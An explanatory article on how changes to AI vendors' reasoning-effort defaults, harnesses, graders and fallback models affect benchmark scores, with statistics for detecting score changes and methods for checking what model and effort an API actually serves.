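Vendors justify most of these changes by citing speed, cost and usage limits. Axios reported that Anthropic denied lowering the default effort because of a shortage of computing power. However, usage limits exist partly to ration computing power, so a setting that makes a subscriber's allowance last longer also saves the vendor capacity. One commenter in InfoQ suspected that Anthropic's concern about delays in idle sessions was a "convenient excuse" for cutting costs. Cherny concedes that cost was a factor, though he describes it in terms of how much of the user's allowance is used up.

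Critics object that people who build their work around a named setting should be able to rely on it. A company may test a task at one level, find the results good enough and automate it. If the vendor later reduces the reasoning at that level, those tests no longer apply to the system in use, and the company may not find out until something goes wrong.

When vendors release a new model, they can reasonably change how much reasoning an effort level uses, because holding the model to the old amount could waste tokens or limit its performance. That reason does not apply to OpenAI's cuts in January, which affected a model already in use. OpenAI corrected Extended because it had reduced that level by accident, but it left Standard at the lower amount, which suggests that it does not regard the label as a commitment to a fixed amount of reasoning.

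If users can choose another level, changing the default does less harm than changing what a label means. When Anthropic moved Claude Code's default from high to medium, users could restore the old setting by selecting high again. ChatGPT subscribers on Standard in January had no way to restore what Standard had previously meant.

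## Can scores taken on different dates be compared?

Two scores from different dates are comparable only if the tester knows what else changed between them. Researchers were already arguing about this in 2023, before models began setting their own reasoning effort.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* One task asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. The October 2023 version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the same as random guessing.

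Its average response also shrank, from 638 characters to 4. The June snapshot ignored the instruction to reason and gave only its answer. The same happened when the researchers asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1.)

| Task and prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
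| Prime numbers, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

On happy numbers, the June snapshot did slightly better than the March one when the prompt asked for the answer alone, but 48 points worse when the prompt asked for reasoning. The missing reasoning therefore explains nearly all of the drop on that task.

The first version of the study, from July 2023, tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that this made a change in guessing look like a loss of ability. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always "composite". They distinguished what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behavior). In their view,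 the study showed a change in behavior but did not show a loss of capability.

The October version supports part of this reply. On the mixed set, the June snapshot labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite. But the March snapshot scored 84%, well above the 50% that a model would get by always answering "prime". The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which are about 19 in 20 of those in the range. The March snapshot apparently checked well enough to spot an even number or a multiple of five, but guessed when the factors were large.

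Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the missing chain-of-thought. They also accepted that a change in behavior can harm users as much as a loss of capability, because prompts and software that worked before may stop working.

### What adaptive reasoning adds

In 2023, anyone could see that GPT-4's reply was missing the reasoning steps, and a different prompt might have restored them. Vendors now hide most reasoning, and some no longer let testers force or prevent it. If a model skips reasoning and gets a question wrong, the tester may be unable to find out whether it could have solved the problem. This makes a model's capability, as distinct from its behavior, harder to measure than before.

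The 2023 reply also assumed that capability comes from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, and that later training mostly affects behavior. That assumption is less safe now. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. A new version can therefore differ in both what it can solve and how often it reasons.

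In slides for a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) told testers to ask whether they are measuring something intrinsic to the model or "an artifact of your prompt". With adaptive reasoning, a score can also depend on how much reasoning the model does, even if the prompt stays the same.

### What can change between two dates

| What can change | Possible effect on the score | What a tester can do |
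|---|---|---|
| Weights | The new version has different abilities or reasons less often | Request a dated snapshot |
| Alias | The same name leads to a new snapshot | Avoid aliases |
| Servers | Faults or lower numerical precision alter the output of the same weights | Repeat the test on several days |
| Router | More questions go to a fast model | Test through the API as well |
| Default effort | The same request gets less reasoning | Set the effort explicitly |
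| Meaning of an effort level | "Medium" produces less reasoning than before | Compare reasoning tokens on the same questions |
| Harness | New instructions, tools or memory change the model's approach | Keep the old version of the software |
| Grader | The same answer earns a different mark | Regrade saved answers with one grader |
| Test set | New questions are harder, or old ones have leaked into training data | Score only shared questions, and add unpublished ones |

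A snapshot protects against only some of these changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, yet they went undetected for weeks.

### Comparisons that isolate a cause

To check for changes over time, a tester can rerun the same questions on the same dated snapshot of the model, with the same effort level, harness and grader. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, and the vendor has kept the weights unchanged as promised, the cause must be the servers or how the vendor applies the effort level. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed audit set for this purpose and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version, precision or settings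 change. The tester should also save every answer, since vendors retire old snapshots and a later rerun may be impossible.

Two versions can be compared on the same day at matched effort or at the vendor's defaults. Doing both separates the effect of the new model from the effect of its new default, such as a hypothetical change from high effort in the older version to medium in the newer one.

| Version | Score at medium effort | Score at high effort |
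|---|---|---|
| Older, default high | 78% | 84% |
| Newer, default medium | 81% | 88% |

A customer who upgrades without changing the settings sees the score fall from 84% to 81%. At matched effort, the newer version scores 3 or 4 points higher, but its lower default effort lowers the score by 6 or 7 points. A tester who had only the two default scores would probably conclude that the model had become worse.

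Two model versions may do different amounts of reasoning at the same effort label, so it helps to plot each version's score against its reasoning token count, adjusted for any change in the tokenizer.

**Comparing the API with the product on the same day.** This measures the combined effect of the product's router, standing instructions and default settings.

Repeating this comparison on a second date can help locate the cause of a score change. Suppose the API scores 85% on both dates, while the product falls from 80% to 72%. The steady API score makes a change in the underlying model unlikely, so the cause is probably in the product. Such a comparison could have exposed the change to Claude Code's default effort in March 2026.

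### When vendors retest older models

Vendors' launch announcements often list scores for several generations of models, but OpenAI's tables don't strictly track progress over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warned that its scores for live models such as o3 came from the models' latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch. The GPT-5.6 card has a similar note. Its section on disallowed content adds that OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets also change, so readers should generally not compare the results directly with scores from outside the table.

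Two scores in the same table are therefore easier to compare than scores from two system cards. But the table shows how the older model performs now, so a customer who wants to know how it performed at launch needs the original card.

Scoring rules can affect scores more than small updates to a model do. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

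| Model | Average length | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 characters | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 characters | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.6 points before the adjustment and trails it by 6.1 after, although the models' answers don't change. Someone who compared GPT-5.1's unadjusted score with GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score would see a 7-point decline, which neither scoring rule produces when applied to both models.

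### How many questions a comparison needs

Chance also affects scores. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly will usually score between 76.5% and 83.5% on a 500-question test.

Suppose a model's true accuracy has fallen from 80% to 77%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The fall must then be at least about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the measured difference. A measured difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and a true fall 0.84 standard errors larger than that will produce a significant result in about four tests out of five. The standard error can therefore be at most 3 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.07 points.

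If the tester draws different questions on each date, the standard error is:

standard error = √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ questions per date]

This reaches 1.07 points at about 2,900 questions per date.

Asking the same questions on both dates is much more efficient, because a question that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, adds no noise to the difference. Suppose 6% of the questions go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right. The score falls by 3 points, and 9% of the questions change outcome. The standard error is then approximately:

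standard error = √(0.09 ÷ number of questions)

About 780 questions are now enough, and the tester would expect roughly 47 losses and 23 gains. The number of questions needed depends heavily on how many outcomes change, even when the overall fall stays at 3 points.

| Questions that change outcome | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 9% | 780 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 34%, as if the two dates were unrelated | 2,900 |

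Adaptive reasoning can move a test to a lower row of this table. For example, a model might get a question right 90% of the time when it reasons and 30% of the time when it answers directly. If the model always reasons, the outcome will differ between two runs 18% of the time. If it reasons on a random half of its runs, the outcome will differ 48% of the time. A model that decides inconsistently whether to reason therefore needs a larger test, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

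### Repeated runs

Many benchmarks have too few questions for these calculations, but a tester can run each question several times. Suppose a test has 300 questions and 9% of the outcomes change between runs by chance alone. With one run on each date, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the tester has only about a 40% chance of detecting a 3-point fall. Three runs on each date reduce the standard error to 1.0 point and raise the chance of detection to about 85%.

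The extra runs make the result more reliable for those 300 questions, but they don't show whether the model has declined on other questions. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, since a server fault could affect every run made in the same hour.

Repeating a test on one version shows how much change to expect from chance. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 survey questions, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June 2023 versions. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8% of the answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real difference between the versions. The tests used a setting that reduces randomness, so these figures are a poor guide to how much today's reasoning models vary.

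### False alarms in daily monitoring

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark of about 105 everyday tasks daily in the second half of August 2026. Running it on all the models it covers costs less than $50. Scores varied enough from day to day to change the rankings, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 often swapped places at the top.

The researchers call this variation meaningful, but a test this small would produce a lot of variation by chance. If 9% of the outcomes change between days, the standard error of a daily difference is 2.9 points, so chance alone can explain swings of up to about 6 points. Models only a few points apart would swap ranks even if no vendor had changed them.

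In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance appeared to worsen between July 20 and 28, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing makes a real decline more plausible, but someone who tracks several models every day will often find a dip shortly before some announcement.

Testing every day makes a false alarm likely. At the 5% level, 30 independent daily tests of an unchanged model have a 79% chance of producing at least one significant result. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the month below 5%, the tester can divide the threshold by 30, to about 0.17%. Detecting the 3-point fall then takes about 1,600 repeated questions a day instead of 780. The tester can do less testing overall by treating a daily alarm only as a reason to run a larger test, with new answers and a comparison chosen in advance.

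The same problem arises when a tester checks many categories at once. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on several kinds of disallowed content at the 10% significance level, without correcting for the number of comparisons. At that level, on average, one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

### Testing whether the served model has changed

Other methods look for any change in the text a service produces, whether or not its answers are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare responses from an API with responses from a trusted reference:

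1. The tester sends about 25 prompts to both, around ten times each, and keeps up to 50 tokens of every response.
2. A program takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match.
3. It compares the number of matches within each set of responses with the number between the two sets. Fewer matches between the sets suggest different models.
4. It shuffles the responses between the sets many times to find out how large a gap chance would produce.

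In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. In the summer of 2024, it detected differences from Meta's released weights in 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models. The test can also use an API's earlier output as the reference, which lets it compare the same API on two dates.

Model Equality Testing could detect a change in effort if the change altered the visible text. The researchers' prompts, which asked models to continue Wikipedia passages, seem unlikely to reveal such a change because they require little reasoning. A model that reasons first might also use up a 50-token limit before it writes any answer. Gao and colleagues note that a tester can compare correctness instead of matching tokens. That version would be more sensitive to effort, but it is essentially a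 benchmark, and the cause of a change would be just as hard to identify.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods against a vendor that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Model Equality Testing rarely detected quantization in smaller models. In larger ones, it did no better than chance when only 20% of the responses came from the quantized version. A router that gives less reasoning to a small share of requests could be similarly hard to detect.

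Benchmarks did little better at detecting quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. Cai and colleagues also point out that if a vendor hides its temperature setting, which controls randomness, a lower score could come from that setting or from a different model. Undisclosed effort creates the same ambiguity, because a benchmark can detect a large cut in effort but cannot distinguish it from a weaker model.

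### Tracking output probabilities

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

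The monitoring involved roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a 5% significance threshold would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore flagged a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, none of which a vendor confirmed. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models and none were in the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

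Whether this method can detect a change in effort depends on how the vendor makes the change. If the effort level is text in the prompt, as in OpenAI's open-weight models, a different level could alter the probabilities for the first token. A rule that ends reasoning earlier might leave those probabilities unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss changes in response length, but they consider such changes rare. Adaptive reasoning may make them more common. The method also requires token probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many vendors' models.

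The team's 2026 method works without them. It uses prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one it outputs. To find these prompts, Chauvin and colleagues send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep any that produce different first tokens. They then watch for a change in the mix of answers. The method worked on most of the 131 endpoints they tried, but it also examines only the first token, so it too can miss changes in effort.

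Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a test based on models' tendency to favor certain answers when asked to pick a letter, number or color. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored reference, for less than five cents. They ran it with thinking off or at the lowest effort available, so it would not detect a cut in reasoning at high effort. Harmless changes, such as adding a neutral instruction or shortening the output limit, sometimes made an unchanged model fail, and the test cannot determine the cause of a failure.

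### Testing for effort alone

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test for whether a relay, a company that resells access to vendors' models, has secretly lowered the effort a customer paid for. The tester sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid effort level and once at a lower one, and a program scores both answers. If the relay has reduced the paid level to the lower one, either answer is equally likely to be better. If the answer at the paid level keeps scoring higher, the two requests must be getting different treatment.

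The test measures evidence as winnings from a bet. The tester starts with one unit and, before each pair, stakes part of the current total on the paid answer. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the tester can check after every pair and stop at 20 without increasing the risk of a false result. If the starting unit is spread evenly over every possible stake from nothing to everything, six straight wins turn it into about 18 units and seven into about 32. Seven pairs take 14 requests, the smallest number the researchers needed.

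The method could certify 20 of the 27 models the researchers tried. On a relay they controlled, it certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of those that had lowered the effort. Six of seven commercial relays failed on at least one model. Some had lowered the effort, while others had raised it, which increases the bill when customers pay by the token.

This test compares two effort levels on the same day, so it cannot show whether the "high" setting has changed since the spring. If a vendor cuts the reasoning at high effort by a third, high may still beat low every time. Storing the gap between the two levels as a reference would not solve the problem. For one model and one type of puzzle, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy ranged from 7 to 26 points across four dates.

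A tester has to combine methods to detect a change in what an effort level means. If the score and the number of reasoning tokens both fall on the same questions at the same setting, while the probabilities for the first token stay the same, a cut in effort is the most likely explanation. The evidence is stronger if a higher effort level restores both the score and the number of tokens.

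## How should benchmarks test and report such models?

A benchmark can measure a model's best performance or what users get with the default settings. These aims need different tests, because reasoning effort, harness and fallback rules can each change a score by tens of points.

### The most a model can do and what users get

To find the most a model can do, a tester raises the effort, allows long answers, uses the tools and settings that suit the model, and keeps the best result. Safety testers need this figure because a person trying to misuse a model won't keep to the default settings. It is also useful to a researcher who has one hard problem and is willing to wait an hour for the answer.

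A test at default settings is a better guide for most buyers, because many people never change them. It also shows how well the model decides when to reason, which a run at maximum effort partly hides.

Results at maximum and default effort can differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's default effort as medium. On the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scores 57 at max and 52 at medium. It takes 19.2 minutes per task at max and 6.6 minutes at medium, and its answer begins after about 200 seconds at max and 6 seconds at medium. A company that picks Astra for customer chat because of the 57, but runs it at the default effort, will be using the setting that scored 52 and has the shorter wait.

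The choice of setting can also change a ranking. Artificial Analysis compared Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the index.

| Effort level | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 53 | 53 |
| Xhigh | 52 | 53 |
| High | 51 | 51 |
| Medium | 50 | 49 |
| Low | 46 | 47 |

The models tie at max effort, Astra leads at medium, and Fable leads at low. If Fable 5.1 defaults to high effort, as Fable 5.2 does, a comparison at default settings would put Fable 5.1 ahead by 51 to 50. Headlines often name a leading model based on gaps this small, although a one-point gap between rounded scores means little.

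Publishing only a model's best score or only its default score would distort vendors' incentives. If models were ranked by best score, a vendor could advertise a mode that few customers use and ship a much cheaper default. If they were ranked by default score, a vendor could raise the default reasoning effort to climb the table, and customers would pay for reasoning they didn't need. Publishing both scores makes either tactic easy to see.

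### What vendors and testers publish now

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it shows a curve across effort levels "rather than report a single score". A curve lets readers see where extra effort stops helping or begins to hurt. For health questions, however, the card still gives one figure per model.

Anthropic reports most Claude Opus 5.5 results at max effort, but for Terminal-Bench 4.0 it compared each model at its best-scoring level, which was xhigh for Opus 5.5 and high for GPT-6 Astra. This is a reasonable way to estimate each model's peak performance, but choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate it. Anthropic gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5 on this test. If five effort levels were equally good and had independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average. Runs on the same tasks have partly correlated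 errors, so the real effect is probably smaller. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the level on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

Artificial Analysis reports more than either vendor, publishing the score, tokens used, time per task and cost for each effort level. However, its chart of long-term progress in *AI Trends* plots only each model's highest-scoring effort level, so it shows the best available performance rather than what users received at the default level.

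Some of the firm's rules also limit how much service failures affect a model's score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its software retries a failed request up to 30 times, and the firm does not publish results affected by persistent failures. Waugh, by contrast, counted GPT-5.2's failed requests on logic puzzles as unsolved, which gave the model a score of 27% instead of about 42%. Both rules are defensible, but readers need to know which one the tester used.

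### A score that penalizes wasted reasoning

When a benchmark reports accuracy and token counts separately, readers have to weigh one against the other. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines them in a single score, using one set of easy questions and one set of hard ones.

The easy set has 1,327 general questions and 133 simple mathematics problems. A typical question asks for the length of a one-meter rod in centimeters. The researchers had a language model write the general questions and kept only those it then answered correctly in all eight attempts. The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 competition mathematics problems. The researchers chose puzzle types on which a small model that reasoned beat a much larger one that didn't by more than 10 points.

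On the easy set, an answer counts only if it is correct and the model used fewer than t thinking tokens:

accuracy under budget t = correct answers with fewer than t thinking tokens ÷ all questions

The researchers average this accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 1,000 tokens, because nearly every reasoning model would fail under a tight budget, while a loose one would leave wasted tokens unpenalized. The result is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, so a correct answer that used k thinking tokens earns 1 − k/1,000 points, or nothing if k is 1,000 or more.

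Suppose a model answers four easy questions.

| Question | Correct? | Thinking tokens | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 200 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Yes | 1,500 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 100 | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy is 75%, but the area under the curve is 1.8 ÷ 4, or 45%. The curve is at 25% for budgets up to 200 tokens, when only the first answer counts, and at 50% for larger budgets.

The hard set has no token penalty. The final score is the F1 score, or harmonic mean, of the two results:

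F1 = 2 × easy area × hard accuracy ÷ (easy area + hard accuracy)

If the model gets 60% of the hard questions right, its F1 score is 2 × 0.45 × 0.60 ÷ 1.05, or 51.4%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot make up for failing one set by excelling at the other.

The measure can reorder models drastically, as some of the published results show.

| Model | Easy accuracy | Easy area | Hard accuracy | F1 |
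|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 96.9% | 96.7% | 18.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 98.3% | 14.6% | 55.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | 93.8% | 20.6% | 29.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 83.3% | 57.9% | 68.3% |
| o3 | 97.5% | 78.6% | 65.0% | 71.1% |

Qwen3-235B solved almost three times as many hard problems with thinking on as with thinking off, but its F1 score fell. It scored below a model with less than a hundredth of its parameters because it used an average of 1,632 tokens on questions that needed almost none.

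A single score can also hide a large drop in hard accuracy if the easy area improves. Suppose a new version of the model in the example answers question 3 without thinking, which raises the easy area to 70%, but its hard accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. F1 falls only from 51.4% to 50.9%, although the model solves a third fewer hard problems. F1 therefore works best as a supplement to the easy area and hard accuracy.

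The token count can also miss reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues count only tokens explicitly marked as thinking, so a model that puts its working in the visible answer is not penalized. Qwen4-Max did this on most mathematics questions with reasoning off, so it would look perfectly efficient. Counting all output tokens would fix this, but it would also penalize answers that are long for good reasons.

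### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

Settings other than effort can also decide a result. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with a human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

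OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens. The model reasoned less before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so the contribution of each is unknown.

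The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The latter two figures appear to come from ARC Prize's unpublished games, so neither comparison is like for like. The settings produced a threefold gain on the public games, so the fivefold gap between 7.8% and 38.3% overstates their effect.

The finding also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing and never committed to a theory. A model that lost all its previous reasoning after each move might well behave that way. This remains a guess, because OpenAI ran its experiment on the next model, not on GPT-5.5, but it shows how easily a tester can mistake the effect of a setting for a trait of the model.

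ARC Prize has serious reasons for using a plain harness, which gives every vendor's model the same minimal interface and requires each model to choose what to keep in its visible notes. The foundation argues in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Comparing models under equal conditions is a third aim, separate from measuring the most a model can do or what users get.

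OpenAI replies that models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so removing it tests them under conditions its own products don't use. It recommends that comparisons use its production settings. That would suit someone choosing a coding agent, but developers whose software still uses OpenAI's older interface might get results closer to the official one.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when vendors use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

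ARC Prize now publishes two results, one from the standard harness and one from a "provider adapter" that retains reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra was an early test of the arrangement.

| Effort level | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
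| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the effort level moves the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness but by about 3 points with the adapter, partly because the adapter scores are close to the maximum. An effort curve therefore applies only to the harness that produced it. The row for "none" is puzzling, since OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra does not accept that level, and ARC Prize doesn't explain how it ran the test.

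OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That sentence does not include the harness or the effort level. Astra's official score is 62.7%, and a reader who knows only one of these numbers will misjudge the model.

Third-party harnesses can have just as large an effect. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent kit, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, while the official score is 30.16%. It presumably used the public games, the only ones open to outsiders.

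### When a different model answers

Testers of Claude Fable 5 had to decide whether to count answers that came from Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, automatic filters checked each prompt for sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts in Anthropic's apps, but the API returned a refusal unless the developer had switched on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

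Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the service with the fallback switched on, counted every answer, and labeled the result with the fallback model's name. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, took over on about 8% of tasks, and the blended score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond's science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th.

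If both GPQA scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8's answers account for the 37.6-point difference, which is two-fifths of all the correct answers credited to Fable 5. The filters must then have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most the 44.4% that Fable 5 did not answer correctly itself. The 93% accurately describes the service with fallback, and the 55.56% is what a developer without the fallback would have received, but neither score is a good measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science.

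A tester can also score only the questions that the named model answered. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, did this and compared other models on the same tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, just behind GPT-5.5 at 23.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted and 22.0% over all tasks. These figures don't quite fit the reported refusal rate of 35%, which would give an overall rate of about 21%. Scoring every model on the same tasks keeps the comparison fair, but the result no longer covers the subjects that the filters block.

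Vals AI's approach is the most useful because one run with the fallback on can supply both scores. The tester counts the fallback answers in one score and marks them wrong in the other. The tester must therefore know which model wrote each answer, but Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer.

A single table can also mix rules. Anthropic ran its Opus 5.5 benchmarks with fallback models, but the table includes a result from the software company Zapier, which counted safeguard interventions as failures. Anthropic discloses this and notes that the score is lower than users would see in practice.

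### A minimum record for a published score

A short record would let readers sort out most of these cases. The entries below describe an invented run in which the model scored 82.8% on 500 questions.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The full dated name, not the alias |
| Date | November 20–22, 2026, on version 2.1 of the test |
| Interface | The vendor's own API, current version |
| Effort | Medium, set explicitly and also the default on that date |
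| Reasoning tokens per question | 10th percentile 0, median 640, 90th percentile 6,200 |
| Share with no reasoning | 31%, with 71% accuracy on these questions and 88% on the rest |
| Failures and refusals | 4 timeouts, 3 token-limit stops and 9 refusals, all marked wrong; no fallback model |
| Harness | Version 1.4, no tools, reasoning kept between turns |
| Cost | $58 at list prices, including retries |

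Reports should give the benchmark's version as well as the date, because a benchmark can change as quickly as a model. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 66 on the Intelligence Index on September 1, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Eight days later, the firm's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a score of 53 for the same model, with Terminal-Bench 4.0 replacing an older version in the index. The model scored 49 on version 5.0 of the index.

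Artificial Analysis publishes total tokens, but these can't replace the distribution because they don't show how often the model reasoned. The share of questions answered with no reasoning is the most informative figure for comparing versions. If the next version scored 75% and this share had risen from 31% to 60%, a reader would know to investigate effort before concluding that the model had become less able. For questions with no reasoning tokens, the tester should also report the length of the visible answers, since they may contain the working.

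A record like this adds almost nothing to the cost of a test, since the harness already handles nearly all the information. Saving the individual answers is even better, because others can then apply a different rule for refusals without paying for another run.

### What a full curve costs

Testing every effort level costs more, by an amount that depends on the kind of test. On the Intelligence Index, Astra generated 54.3 million output tokens at max effort and 140.7 million across all five levels. At $50 per million, output costs about $7,000 for all five levels, compared with $2,700 for max alone. Testing only max and the default takes 72.5 million tokens, a third more than max alone. For an independent tester with a limited budget, testing those two levels is probably the best value.

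Lower effort can cost more when a model acts over many steps. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra cost about $26,000 at max effort and almost $50,000 with no reasoning. Running all six effort levels cost about $240,000, nine times as much as max alone, and the adapter runs brought the total to about $358,500. Each of the 12 runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

That policy also provides for only one run per result, so the difference between Astra's 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max may be due to chance. For the same money, ARC Prize might have gotten more certain results by running two levels several times instead of six levels once. Testers could also save money by running every level on a random fifth of the tasks and only the default and highest levels on all of them. The margin of error on the smaller sample would be a little more than twice as wide,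 but still narrow enough to reveal a drop of 20 or 30 points.

### What vendors would have to disclose

To complete the record, testers need vendors to provide an accurate count of reasoning tokens for every request, the name of the model that produced each answer, and a dated list of changes to default settings. Vendors could provide all of this without revealing the text of a model's reasoning, which they have commercial reasons to protect.

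Selected evaluators already get much more access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced models, received the raw chain-of-thought, a version of the model called "railfree", and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Evaluators with this kind of access can answer questions that they couldn't answer from token counts, but other researchers can't repeat the work. OpenAI could at least publish the harness guide without revealing any of the model's reasoning.

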